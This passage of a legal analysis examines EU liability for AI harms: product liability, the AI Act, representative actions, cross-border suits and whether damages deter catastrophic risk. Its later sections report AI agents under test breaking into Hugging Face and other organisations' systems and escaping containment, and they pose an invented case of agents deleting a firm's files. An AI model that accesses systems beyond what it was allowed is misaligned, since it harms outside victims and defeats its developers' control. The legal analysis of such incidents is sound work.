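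The start-up's insolvency would also limit what the American company gains from its contract. If the start-up fails before it has paid everyone and the model was defective, the remaining users can still claim in full from the American company. The company would then recover little from the start-up under the indemnity unless an insurer covers it. If only the app was defective, those users may get nothing. The PLD allows member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies through national schemes but doesn't require them to.

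## Can many victims sue a model provider together?

Yes, a consumer organisation can sue a model provider on behalf of many victims. EU law requires every member state to offer a procedure for this, and the laws it covers include the AI Act and the PLD. The procedure works best for stopping an unlawful practice or recovering the same small loss for thousands of people, but it works badly for injuries like the medication user's, because a court has to look at each patient's tablets, illnesses and losses separately.

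### How a representative action works

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive (RAD), allows only a "qualified entity" to bring a collective case. This is a consumer organisation or public body that a member state has designated to bring such cases. A victim can't start one on behalf of the others, as she could in an American class action.

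An organisation that wants to sue in another member state must be non-profit, have at least 12 months of public work in consumer protection, and be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case. Courts in other member states must accept its designation as proof that it may sue. Organisations from different member states can also bring one case together.

A qualified entity can ask for an injunction, redress or both. An injunction orders the company to stop a practice. To get one, the entity doesn't need consumers to sign up, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless, which avoids much of what makes AI claims hard. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that parents may see what a chatbot told their child but can hardly find out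 how the company designed it to respond to a lonely child. A qualified entity could start from the messages alone, although it would still have to show that the practice broke a law the RAD covers.

Redress means compensation, a refund, a repair or a similar remedy. Member states choose whether consumers have to join the case (opt-in) or are included unless they leave it (opt-out). People who live outside the country where the court sits always have to opt in. People covered by the case can't bring a separate claim against the same company on the same grounds.

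The losing side pays the winner's legal costs, but individual consumers normally pay at most a modest entry fee, if national law allows one. An outside investor may finance a redress action where national law permits it, but not against its own competitor, and it may not steer the organisation's decisions to consumers' disadvantage. Irish law still largely prohibits this kind of funding, which is an obstacle because OpenAI and Anthropic supply their European customers through Irish companies.

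The RAD also fills two gaps that individual victims face. The PLD's disclosure rules reach only the defendant, but Article 18 of the RAD extends disclosure to third parties, subject to national procedure and confidentiality rules. The RAD stops limitation periods from running on consumers' claims while an action for an injunction or redress is pending, which a Commission investigation under the AI Act does not do.

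### Which claims against a model provider qualify?

The RAD applies to breaches of the EU laws listed in its first annex, if the breach harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. Several of them could support a claim against a model provider:

| Listed law | What an organisation could demand | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | An end to a prohibited practice or to a breach of the model rules | The Act itself gives no right to compensation |
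| PLD | Compensation for injury, damaged property or lost private data | Each victim's harm may need separate proof |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | An end to unlawful training on personal data, and compensation | Each person must have suffered some damage |
| Digital Content Directive | A refund or price reduction for a faulty chatbot subscription | The user needs a contract with the provider |
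| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | An end to misleading claims about a model, and compensation for people they harmed | The integrator often does the advertising |

The annex still names the old product liability directive of 1985, but under Article 21 of the PLD such references now mean the PLD.

*Article 110* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, adds the Act to the annex as point 68, a number that the Digital Services Act already had. This looks like a drafting slip and shouldn't affect whether the AI Act is covered. Byrne (2025), in *The Representative Actions Directive And The Rise Of Artificial Intelligence*, says the coverage starts on 2 August 2026.

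Article 110 adds the whole AI Act to the annex, which lists only particular articles of some other laws. This gives claimants a good answer to the argument that only the Commission may enforce the rules for general-purpose models, because lawmakers could have left those rules off the list if they had wanted to keep them out of the civil courts.

But many breaches of the model rules don't hurt consumers. A missing summary of training data mainly affects copyright holders. An organisation would have a better case if a provider of a model with systemic risk failed to reduce a danger to the public. Providers that sell their own chatbot are more exposed, because they must also follow the Act's rules for systems. These include a ban on AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

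The AILD would have added itself to the same annex. Its definition of a claimant included anyone acting for several injured people, so an organisation could have used its disclosure orders and presumption of causation for a whole group. The withdrawal matters most in countries such as Ireland, whose law limits representative actions to the listed EU laws, so a consumer organisation can't bring one over ordinary negligence. German and Dutch law also allow collective claims on other grounds, so organisations there lost only the rules that would have made their claims easier to prove.

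### When 200,000 people each lose €150

Suppose the American company sells consumers its own assistant, which can manage their subscriptions. After an update the company barely tested, the assistant renews subscriptions that users told it to cancel. This costs 200,000 people €150 each, or €30 million in total. None of them sues, because a lawyer would cost more than €150 and the loser may have to pay the other side's costs. The PLD doesn't help, since they lost only money. But they have a contract with the company, and German and Dutch contract law can both compensate such a loss.

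If all the users live in Germany, a consumer association can bring a redress action before a Higher Regional Court. It has to show plausibly that at least 50 consumers may be affected and that their claims are essentially similar. This should be easy, because one update caused the same error for everyone. Users who want to take part must enter their claims in a public register no later than three weeks after the hearing ends.

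The court first decides whether the company is liable in principle and gives the parties a chance to settle. If they don't settle, the court sets a total amount, and an administrator checks each registered claim and pays the valid ones. Any money left over goes back to the company.

If 5% of the users register, 10,000 people share €1.5 million and the company keeps the other €28.5 million it would have owed. Few people are likely to fill in a form for €150, but registration can work on a large scale when people have more at stake. More than 400,000 Volkswagen owners registered for a German collective action over diesel emissions, and many of them later received thousands of euros each.

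Low registration also makes the case hard to finance. Germany doesn't allow an action if the funder is promised more than 10% of what the company has to pay. If a funder spends €500,000 that the losing company doesn't have to reimburse, the award must be at least €5 million for the funder to break even. That would require about 33,300 users, or one in six, to register. An association can still use its own money, and German law caps the sum on which courts calculate legal costs, which limits how much the association could lose.

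If all the users live in the Netherlands instead, a foundation or association can sue on behalf of all of them. It must first try to negotiate with the company. Once it has filed the case in a public register, other organisations normally have three months to bring competing actions over the same events. The court checks the organisation's management and funding, whether the case has a close enough connection to the Netherlands, and whether a collective action is more efficient than separate claims. If several organisations qualify, the court usually appoints one to lead.

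Dutch residents then have at least a month to opt out. If the parties still can't settle, the court rules on liability and can set damages for different categories of victims. In this example, a single category might be enough.

| | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Invented assumption | 5% register, and all of them collect | 1% opt out, and 30% of the rest collect |
| People the judgment covers | 10,000 | 198,000 |
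| Their combined loss | €1.5 million | €29.7 million |
| Amount the company pays | €1.5 million | €8.9 million |

The same mistake costs the company about six times as much under the Dutch procedure. Even there, the company pays less than a third of the damage if most people never collect their money. German users couldn't benefit from the Dutch opt-out rule, since people living abroad normally have to opt in.

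The result could be very different if the start-up sells the assistant and the American company only supplies the model, because the users' contract is then with the start-up. If the start-up goes bankrupt, German users have little chance against the American company, because German negligence law mostly doesn't compensate purely financial loss. Dutch law is more open to such claims, but the foundation would have to prove that careless testing of the model caused the wrong renewals. The AILD would have let a court presume that link for all 198,000 people at once, if the foundation first showed that the company had broken a duty meant to protect them.

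### Injuries, distress and business losses

A collective claim needs questions that a court can answer once for all claimants. For the medication app, these might be whether the model was defective and whether it made the app defective. The court would have to decide separately for each patient whether they would have taken the tablets anyway, or whether their symptoms came from an older illness.

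Germany has a second procedure that partly solves this problem. In a model declaratory action, an association asks the court to decide only the common questions, and the answers bind the company and every registered consumer. The medication app's users could establish together that a particular version of the model was defective, so the expensive expert work on it would need to happen only once. They would still need a settlement, or individual lawsuits in which they proved their own injuries, to get any money.

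Distress is difficult to claim collectively because it varies from person to person, but data protection cases show that courts can identify a minimum harm that all the victims share. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023) that breaking the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation, though the damage need not be serious. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that losing control of their data was enough to count as damage for Facebook users whose data strangers had scraped from the site. It indicated that about €100 might be appropriate for this loss alone. The next month, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) brought a model declaratory action against Facebook's owner, Meta, over the same leak.

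The same approach could work if a provider unlawfully trained a model on millions of people's private messages, because the loss of control would be much the same for each of them. It wouldn't work for people who became anxious or dependent after talking to a chatbot. In those cases, the PLD also requires medically recognised harm, which each claimant would have to show with her own records.

The RAD protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. The start-up can't use it to recover its losses from a defective model, and a job applicant rejected by biased software may not qualify either, because she was looking for work. National procedures can cover more claimants. Germany treats businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million as consumers for this purpose, and the Dutch procedure is open to companies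 of any size.

Most companies that have sued model providers in Europe have relied on copyright and gone to court alone. The Dutch firm Icecat is claiming €155 million from OpenAI in Amsterdam, according to Fakti's *OpenAI faces €155 million lawsuit*. It alleges that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on its product database without a licence. A company with a claim that large can pursue it without a collective procedure.

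### Actions over AI so far

Consumer organisations have already taken AI companies to court, but mostly over how the companies treat data or customers:

| Defendant | Claimant | Legal basis | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association | GDPR and Digital Markets Act | Cologne court refused an interim injunction in May 2025 |
| Meta | SOMI, a Dutch foundation | Mainly data protection | Schleswig court refused an interim injunction in August 2025 |
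| Aesthetify, a clinic | Verbraucherzentrale NRW | Misleading advertising | Claimant won in May 2026; court allowed an appeal |
| Anthropic | Citizens' Voice, a Portuguese consumer association | Portuguese consumer law | Filed in July 2026 |

The first two concerned Meta's plan to train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The Cologne court ruled four days before the training was due to begin, which shows that a representative action can be very fast. But the judges had time for only a preliminary review, in which they accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the data. SOMI, suing from another member state, lost because it waited too long to ask for an urgent order.

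A full case can take far longer. In another data protection dispute, between vzbv and Facebook over its App Center, a Berlin court gave the first judgment in 2014 and the Federal Court of Justice gave the final one in March 2025, after two references to the EU Court of Justice. Over such a period, a model provider would have replaced its model many times. Ireland's first representative action, a GDPR case by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties over online advertising, got the High Court's permission to proceed only in May 2025, according to Byrne.

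The case against the clinic whose chatbot called its directors medical specialists shows how useful an injunction can be when an AI gives false information. The association didn't have to find a patient the chatbot had deceived. But it sued the deployer and won no compensation.

The Portuguese case is about customer service. According to ECO's *Anthropic processada em Portugal por não ter livro de reclamações* (2026), a customer said that Anthropic had charged him for a Claude subscription he never ordered and that he found nowhere to complain. Portuguese law requires businesses that deal with the public to offer an official complaints book. Citizens' Voice wants the court to make Anthropic provide one, with a penalty of at least €20,000 for each day it disobeys the judgment. It also wants compensation for people who tried and failed to complain, of at least €500 a day until the book is available.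 The association's president told ECO that nobody could know how many such people there were. He expected the case to be simpler because Anthropic isn't established in the EU, but this may be too optimistic, since the company sells to European customers through its Irish subsidiary.

Other groups have organised collective claims outside consumer law. DPCMO, which represents many Danish media companies, announced a copyright suit against OpenAI in February 2026 after the company declined to negotiate, according to Європейська правда's *У Данії подають позов проти розробника ChatGPT через використання контенту ЗМІ* (2026). DPCMO expects the case to take many years.

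None of these actions seeks compensation for harm that a model's output did to consumers. This is partly because the AI Act was added to the annex only in August 2026 and the PLD covers only products released after 8 December. It is probably also because a dangerous answer usually affects people differently, while unlawful training and missing complaints books affect everyone in much the same way.

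### The objection about abusive litigation

Business groups have long warned that collective actions would bring American-style litigation to Europe, with investors choosing targets by likely payout. The worry has some basis. Suppose the American company thinks it has a 90% chance of winning the Dutch case. Its expected loss is still 10% of €8.9 million, or €890,000, so it might sensibly pay €500,000 to settle a claim that is probably wrong. Claims for non-material harm can be much larger. In May 2025 the privacy group noyb, which is a qualified entity in Ireland, threatened to sue Meta over AI training and calculated that €500 for each European user would come to about €200 billion.

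Under the RAD's safeguards, courts must be able to dismiss obviously unfounded cases early and to reject an organisation whose funding breaks the rules, and an organisation that loses generally pays the company's costs. The European Parliament wanted more safeguards, and in 2022 it adopted a report by Axel Voss, who later handled the AILD, calling for a law that would normally require funders to leave claimants at least 60% of any award. The Commission had not proposed such a law by the end of 2025.

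There is little evidence of a flood of cases. In September 2025 Byrne wrote that organisations had brought only a limited number of actions across the EU. Bulgaria's consumer authority has filed 32 since the start of 2025, according to Fakti's *CPC files class-action lawsuits against four companies*. That figure is approximate, because the report's breakdown of 12 wins and 21 pending cases adds up to 33. The four new cases it describes are about unfair contract terms, and a public authority has no investors expecting a return from its cases. In Portugal, Citizens' Voice has filed more than a hundred collective actions since 2021, so one organisation can produce a lot of litigation, but the number of actions is not evidence that its claims are weak.

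Better figures will come slowly, because member states don't have to send the Commission their first data on concluded cases until 26 June 2027, and the Commission will evaluate the directive no earlier than June 2028. For now, a model provider that causes small losses to many people is more likely to face no claim at all than an abusive claim, especially in countries where victims have to opt in.

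## Can a victim sue over a model still in testing, or a provider abroad?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Google each admitted that models they were testing that year had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Agents from these and other developers also attacked European companies and websites, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

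A European company that suffers such a break-in can usually sue at home, but it has to prove negligence under national law. The PLD doesn't help it, and the AI Act may not cover the test at all. If it wins, it may still need an American court to collect the money.

Suppose that in 2027 an American company tests an unreleased model, and the model's agents break into the computers of a photo-printing firm in Hamburg and delete files. The firm closes for three days and loses €400,000: €50,000 to restore files, €70,000 to investigate, €200,000 in lost profit and €80,000 in penalties for late deliveries. Some of its customers lose their only copies of family photographs.

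### Product liability before release

In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the AILD's withdrawal to Parliament, saying that the AI Act and the PLD already cover certain aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Neither law would compensate the firm, because the Act gives victims no money and the PLD compensates only natural persons.

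The customers are natural persons, and the PLD covers the loss of private data. But the company could argue in its defence that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service. Putting a model into service means first using it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A test on American servers probably counts as neither. The customers could argue that the company used its model in the EU because the agents ran commands on a computer in Hamburg. That is a strained reading of "use", since the company was running the model on its own machines and had no plan to access anyone else's.

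The Court of Justice's decisions on the old directive also favour the company. In *O'Byrne* (C-127/04, 2006) the Court held that a product enters circulation when it leaves the manufacturing process and enters a marketing process. In *Veedfald* (C-203/99, 2001) it said the defence mainly covers cases where someone other than the producer took the product out of production.

An agent could escape by itself, without being stolen. Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels researcher, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. As the PLD is worded, the defence depends on whether the company supplied the product, so it seems to be available even to a laboratory that took no precautions.

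The defence that a model was not yet on the market is weaker if the company already sells the model it was testing. The company may use the same weights to serve customers and run tests on the same day, so a court could reasonably say that the product was on the market. The company could compare its laboratory model to a carmaker's unsold test car, but a test car is separate from the cars customers buy, while a hosted model has no separate customer copy. A preview for selected European customers also counts as supply, even if the company calls it a beta version.

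### What care does a test require?

German negligence law requires anyone who creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions to protect others. Courts consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, and how much the precautions would cost. A court might expect a company testing agents with hacking skills to block or restrict their internet access, monitor them, be able to stop them quickly and warn any outsider they reach.

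The company can't avoid liability by saying that the agents acted on their own. The firm's complaint is that people at the company failed to contain them, and containment was necessary because the agents could act independently. The first company whose agents escaped could have argued that nobody expected it, but that is much harder to argue now that several companies have published accounts of similar incidents.

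The company might also argue that break-ins are extremely rare. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases, or about one in 47,000. But a company that repeated that many runs with the same precautions would expect about three more break-ins and would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding them. This estimate is rough because it treats every run as equally risky. If each break-in costs a victim €400,000, as in the invented case, the expected damage is €1.2 million. German courts don't apply a formula, but a company that refused to spend €200,000 on a safeguard that would prevent most of this damage would struggle to call that reasonable.

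The photo firm has some advantages over the medication app's user in proving its case. It needs to show only that better containment would have kept the agents out, not why the model chose its target. It can also look at its own logs. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack on its systems, according to Hardwareluxx.

But the firm may not know whom to sue. Henna Virkkunen told journalists that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, ECO reports. The AI Act's incident reports go to the AI Office, not to the victim. A firm that finds traces of an intruder may assume the intruder was an ordinary criminal.

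Once the firm has identified the company, it still needs to know how the company ran the test. German courts can require a defendant to explain facts that only it knows, and can accept the claimant's version if the defendant refuses. US federal courts have a stronger power under section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code. They may order a person or company in their district to produce documents for use in a foreign lawsuit. The firm could ask a court in California for the test logs while suing in Hamburg. The judge may refuse or narrow the request, for example to protect trade secrets.

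If the firm had protected a server with a default password, a German court could make it bear part of the loss.

### Which losses count?

German negligence law protects property better than purely financial interests. Appeal courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the device that stores it, so if the agents deleted files on the firm's own servers, the firm can claim the cost of restoring them and the resulting lost profit. If the firm rents its servers from a cloud company, the damaged device belongs to that company, and lawyers disagree about whether the firm has a protected right in the data itself.

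If the agents only copied files, the firm has no property damage to claim for. It could instead rely on a right to run its business undisturbed, which German courts developed to fill gaps like this one. But the interference must be aimed at the business. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a factory's claim against a builder who had cut its power cable, because the cable could just as well have supplied someone else. Agents that enter the firm's own systems interfere with its business much more directly than a builder who cuts a cable. The company would reply that the agents were trying to complete a test and were not targeting the firm's photo-printing business.

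A claimant can base a civil claim on Germany's criminal laws against hacking, but those laws require intent, and the company's staff did not intend the break-in.

French law would be more favourable to a firm in Lyon because it compensates purely financial loss if the claimant proves fault and shows that the loss is direct and certain.

| What the agents did | German negligence law | French negligence law |
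|---|---|---|
| Deleted files on the firm's own servers | Probably the full €400,000 | The full €400,000 |
| Deleted files on rented servers | Uncertain | The full €400,000 |
| Copied files and deleted nothing, so €50,000 less damage | €350,000 if the court finds an interference with the business, otherwise nothing | €350,000 |

A French claimant might not need to prove fault. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people strictly liable for damage caused by things in their custody, meaning things they use, direct and control. French lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing. If it does, the company would argue that it had lost control of the agents. But in the leading case, from 1941, a car owner escaped liability because a thief had taken control of the car, whereas nobody took control of the agents.

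Customers whose personal data leaked could also sue the firm. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that an organisation doesn't escape liability for a data leak merely because outsiders caused it. The firm would then want to add any compensation it paid customers to its claim against the American company.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reports that four members of the European Parliament, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, are calling for a new liability law. According to The New Indian Express, they say current rules don't apply to the "research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejected this, saying the Commission can enforce the AI Act from the testing phase if a provider loses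 control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

The Act's text supports the MEPs' position more clearly. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models before they reach the market or go into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers rely on the research exemption to argue that the Act doesn't cover testing.

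The exception in Article 2(8) for "testing in real world conditions" doesn't cover an agent that accidentally escapes and attacks a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which a company carries out to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's test for high-impact capabilities, and a provider can learn this before release. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

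These provisions show that lawmakers cared about what happens during development, but they bind only providers of general-purpose models, so the definition and the exclusion remain obstacles. Regnier's condition about the internal market doesn't appear in Article 2 either. It resembles the definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition describes a kind of danger and doesn't extend the Act's scope.

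One Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, Punto Informatico reports. This is narrower than the claim that the duties cover the whole lifecycle, and it has the odd result that a company would have no duty to prevent a model's escape until the escape had happened.

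Both sides can be right, depending on whether and when the model reaches the EU market. If the model was already on the EU market, the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer applies, so the provider's safety duties cover further tests. If the company releases the model in the EU after the incident, it must first have dealt with the risks that arose during development. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told The New Indian Express that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. If the company never releases the model in the EU, the MEPs' reading is much stronger. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) mentions that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

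The dispute affects only one of the photo firm's arguments. If the Act applies, the firm can argue that the company broke a legal duty, though it is uncertain whom that duty protects. German negligence law applies to the test either way, just as it applies to a chemical company's experiments. The MEPs therefore overstate the problem when they call Europeans unprotected, although a negligence claim is a poor substitute for strict liability if a firm can't afford to pursue it.

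### Where can the firm sue?

The Brussels Ia Regulation decides which EU country's courts can hear most civil cases. A claimant can sue an EU-based defendant in the defendant's home country. In a tort case, the claimant can also sue where the damage occurred or where the defendant acted. If Mistral's agents had broken into the firm, the firm could sue in France or Hamburg.

Article 6 mostly leaves jurisdiction over defendants outside the EU to national law. Germany's Code of Civil Procedure allows a claimant to sue where the tort took place, which German courts interpret to include the place where the claimant suffered the harm. The photo firm can therefore sue the American company in Hamburg. France's Civil Code goes further and lets French claimants sue foreigners in France even if the case has no other link with the country.

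The firm never accepted the American company's terms of service, so the liability cap and arbitration clause in those terms don't bind it. That could change if the firm also buys access to the company's models. The company would then argue that the claim relates to their contract, and the firm would reply that the break-in had nothing to do with the service it bought.

### Can it sue the Irish subsidiary?

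OpenAI and Anthropic supply European customers through Irish companies, which a German firm could sue more easily than their American parent companies. But a subsidiary is a separate company and isn't liable for its parent's negligence, so the firm would need to show that the Irish company itself did something wrong, for example that its staff helped run the test.

Competition law makes an exception when a parent and its subsidiary form one economic unit. On that basis, the Court of Justice allowed a victim of a price cartel to sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement in *Sumal* (C-882/19, 2021). National negligence law has no general rule of this kind. The firm also can't use Brussels Ia to add the American parent to a case against the Irish company, because the Court held in *Sapir* (C-645/11, 2013) that the rule on joint defendants doesn't cover companies based outside the EU.

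The medication app's user is in a much better position, because the app's model is on the market and the PLD lets her sue defendants in Europe. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, Article 8 also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable for a defective product or component. An importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market, such as an Irish subsidiary that sells its non-EU parent's model to European customers.

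An authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that acts for the manufacturer under a written mandate. The AI Act requires most model providers from outside the EU to appoint one before they release a model there. This mandate should meet the PLD's definition, which requires only a mandate for "specified tasks", so the user may be able to sue the representative without showing that it did anything wrong. Some companies that charge to act as representatives may not have accounted for this risk in their fees.

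A model in testing has no importer, and its provider may not have appointed a representative yet.

### Which country's law applies?

Under Article 4 of the Rome II Regulation, the default is the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where any indirect consequences occur. If the firm's damaged servers are in Hamburg, German law applies by default.

The place of damage is harder to determine if the firm stores its files on rented servers in, say, Virginia. The AI company would argue that the damage occurred there and that the shutdown in Hamburg was only an indirect consequence. The firm would argue that it lost the ability to run its business, and that this loss occurred in Hamburg. The firm's view seems fairer, since customers often don't know which data centre holds their files and a cloud company can move them overnight. But the Court of Justice hasn't decided where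 the damage occurs when a company's data is attacked. The answer could also affect whether a German court can hear the case.

Even if German law applies, the company may benefit from the rules of the place where it ran the test. Article 17 of Rome II requires courts to take account, as a matter of fact, of the safety rules in force where and when the defendant acted. If California had prescribed certain safeguards and the company had used them, a German judge should consider that, but could still find the safeguards inadequate.

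### Collecting the money in the United States

No treaty in force requires the United States and the EU to enforce each other's civil judgments. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention binds the EU, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. Ratification would not help the photo firm much, because for torts the convention covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the defendant's harmful act took place in the country that gave the judgment. The American company ran its test in the United States, so a judgment from an EU court would not meet that last condition.

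The firm would instead rely on American state law. Under a California statute, the state's courts normally recognise final foreign money judgments unless one of several exceptions applies. The greatest risk for the firm is the exception for cases where the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. American courts usually ask whether the defendant deliberately directed its conduct at the place where the claimant sued. The company would say that it never aimed anything at Hamburg and that its agents chose the target.

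This gives the company a difficult choice when the Hamburg claim arrives. If it defends the case on the merits, it submits to the German court and largely loses the objection. If it stays away, the court can give judgment without hearing its side, and the claimant can then enforce that judgment throughout the EU under Brussels Ia, even though the defendant is American. In Ireland, the claimant could try to seize the parent's shares in its subsidiary or money the subsidiary owes the parent. A large provider with valuable European business would probably defend the case.

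The firm could avoid the enforcement problem by suing in California from the start. Each side there usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins, and can demand extensive evidence from the other. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act also lets a computer's owner claim compensation from someone who knowingly accesses it without permission. The firm would have to persuade the court that a company can "knowingly" access a computer through agents that nobody told to attack.

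Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), an American non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the case may help to answer that question. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group as saying that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the computer access law and is suing under California's unfair competition law, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

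The agents did not attack LASST. The group claims it was harmed by having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The court may therefore decide the case on whether LASST was entitled to sue, without reaching the question that matters to the photo firm. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to order safer development practices. The unfair competition law doesn't allow private claimants to recover damages.

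Hugging Face has a much more obvious claim but has not sued. Playtech reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing. A photo-printing firm that lost €400,000 has less to gain from a lawsuit and less influence in a negotiation.

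## Could compensation deter catastrophic risk?

Compensation could deter catastrophic risk only to a limited extent. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, but that incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds its assets, because it can't lose more than it owns. European law weakens the incentive further, because courts rarely award damages beyond compensation and many claimants have to prove fault. The AILD would have made a successful claim more likely without changing how much a company could pay. Compulsory insurance could do more, but only if insurers could judge how safe a model is, and in 2025 and 2026 many of them were trying to avoid covering AI risks altogether.

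### How liability makes a company careful

Economists treat damages as a price on causing harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes a company that chooses how much care to take, which costs it x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes a loss L. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost:

x + p(x) × L

If a safety test costs €1 million and prevents €3 million in expected injury costs, the company should run it. If a second test costs another €1 million but prevents only €500,000, the company should stop after the first. A company that has to pay for every injury will make these choices on its own.

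A negligence rule deters differently from strict liability. It gives the company a strong reason to meet the standard of care that courts set, because the company then pays no compensation.

### When the company can't pay

Shavell calls a company judgment-proof if it can't pay everything it owes its victims. In one of his examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on safety.

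For a model provider, the financial incentive is roughly:

Expected liability = probability of harm × probability that a court holds the company liable × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €1 trillion in harm. The provider can pay at most €100 billion, the value of its assets, and the victims have a 50% chance of winning. The provider's expected liability is 0.001 × 0.5 × €100 billion, or €50 million. The expected harm is €1 billion, so this liability covers only a twentieth of it.

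Now suppose a safeguard costing €200 million would halve the risk. It would prevent €500 million in expected harm but reduce the provider's expected liability by only €25 million. The provider might still buy it, because its managers don't want to cause a disaster, but the threat of damages alone wouldn't persuade it.

Victims might not be able to collect even €100 billion. Investors value AI companies largely for their expected future profits, and those might be much lower for a company that had just caused a disaster.

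Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns below follow from his figures if the developer always has to pay as much as it can:

| Safety programme | Its cost | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
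|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer.

Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence, which he says would give the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the two better programmes. He is right if courts require the advanced programme, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million it would expect to lose with the basic one. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer is better off choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. It would need assets of about $30 billion before the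 comprehensive programme became cheaper, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore gives better incentives here, but only to companies within a fairly narrow range of wealth.

Economists also disagree about which rule works better near insolvency. Shavell treated care as effort that doesn't use up the company's money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) found that strict liability leads to more care when care costs money, as safety testing does.

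### Can releasing a model be negligent in itself?

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, prefers strict liability for another reason. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence rules can't cover dangers that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court couldn't name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A 2009 German case about car airbags supports him. The Federal Court of Justice said that a manufacturer who can't design a danger out of a product must consider whether it may sell the product at all. The medication app's user could make the same argument against a provider that says nobody knows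 how to stop models from inventing medical facts.

The PLD falls between the two rules. It requires a defect, so making a model safer can free the provider from liability as well as prevent accidents.

### How European law weakens the incentive

European damages can fall well short of the harm even if the company is solvent, especially when people die. German law doesn't compensate the loss of life itself. Close relatives can claim for their grief, and dependants for the support they have lost. When Germany introduced the payments for grief in 2017, the government expected them to average about €10,000 per relative. If an AI disaster killed one million people and each left three relatives who could claim, these payments would total €30 billion. Lost support would add to this, but the total could still be small compared with the value of the lives. The US Department of Transportation values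 preventing one death at more than $13 million.

If a disaster kills whole families, there may be nobody left to claim compensation for their deaths. If it destroys the courts or kills everyone, the expected liability is zero, however high the legal damages would have been.

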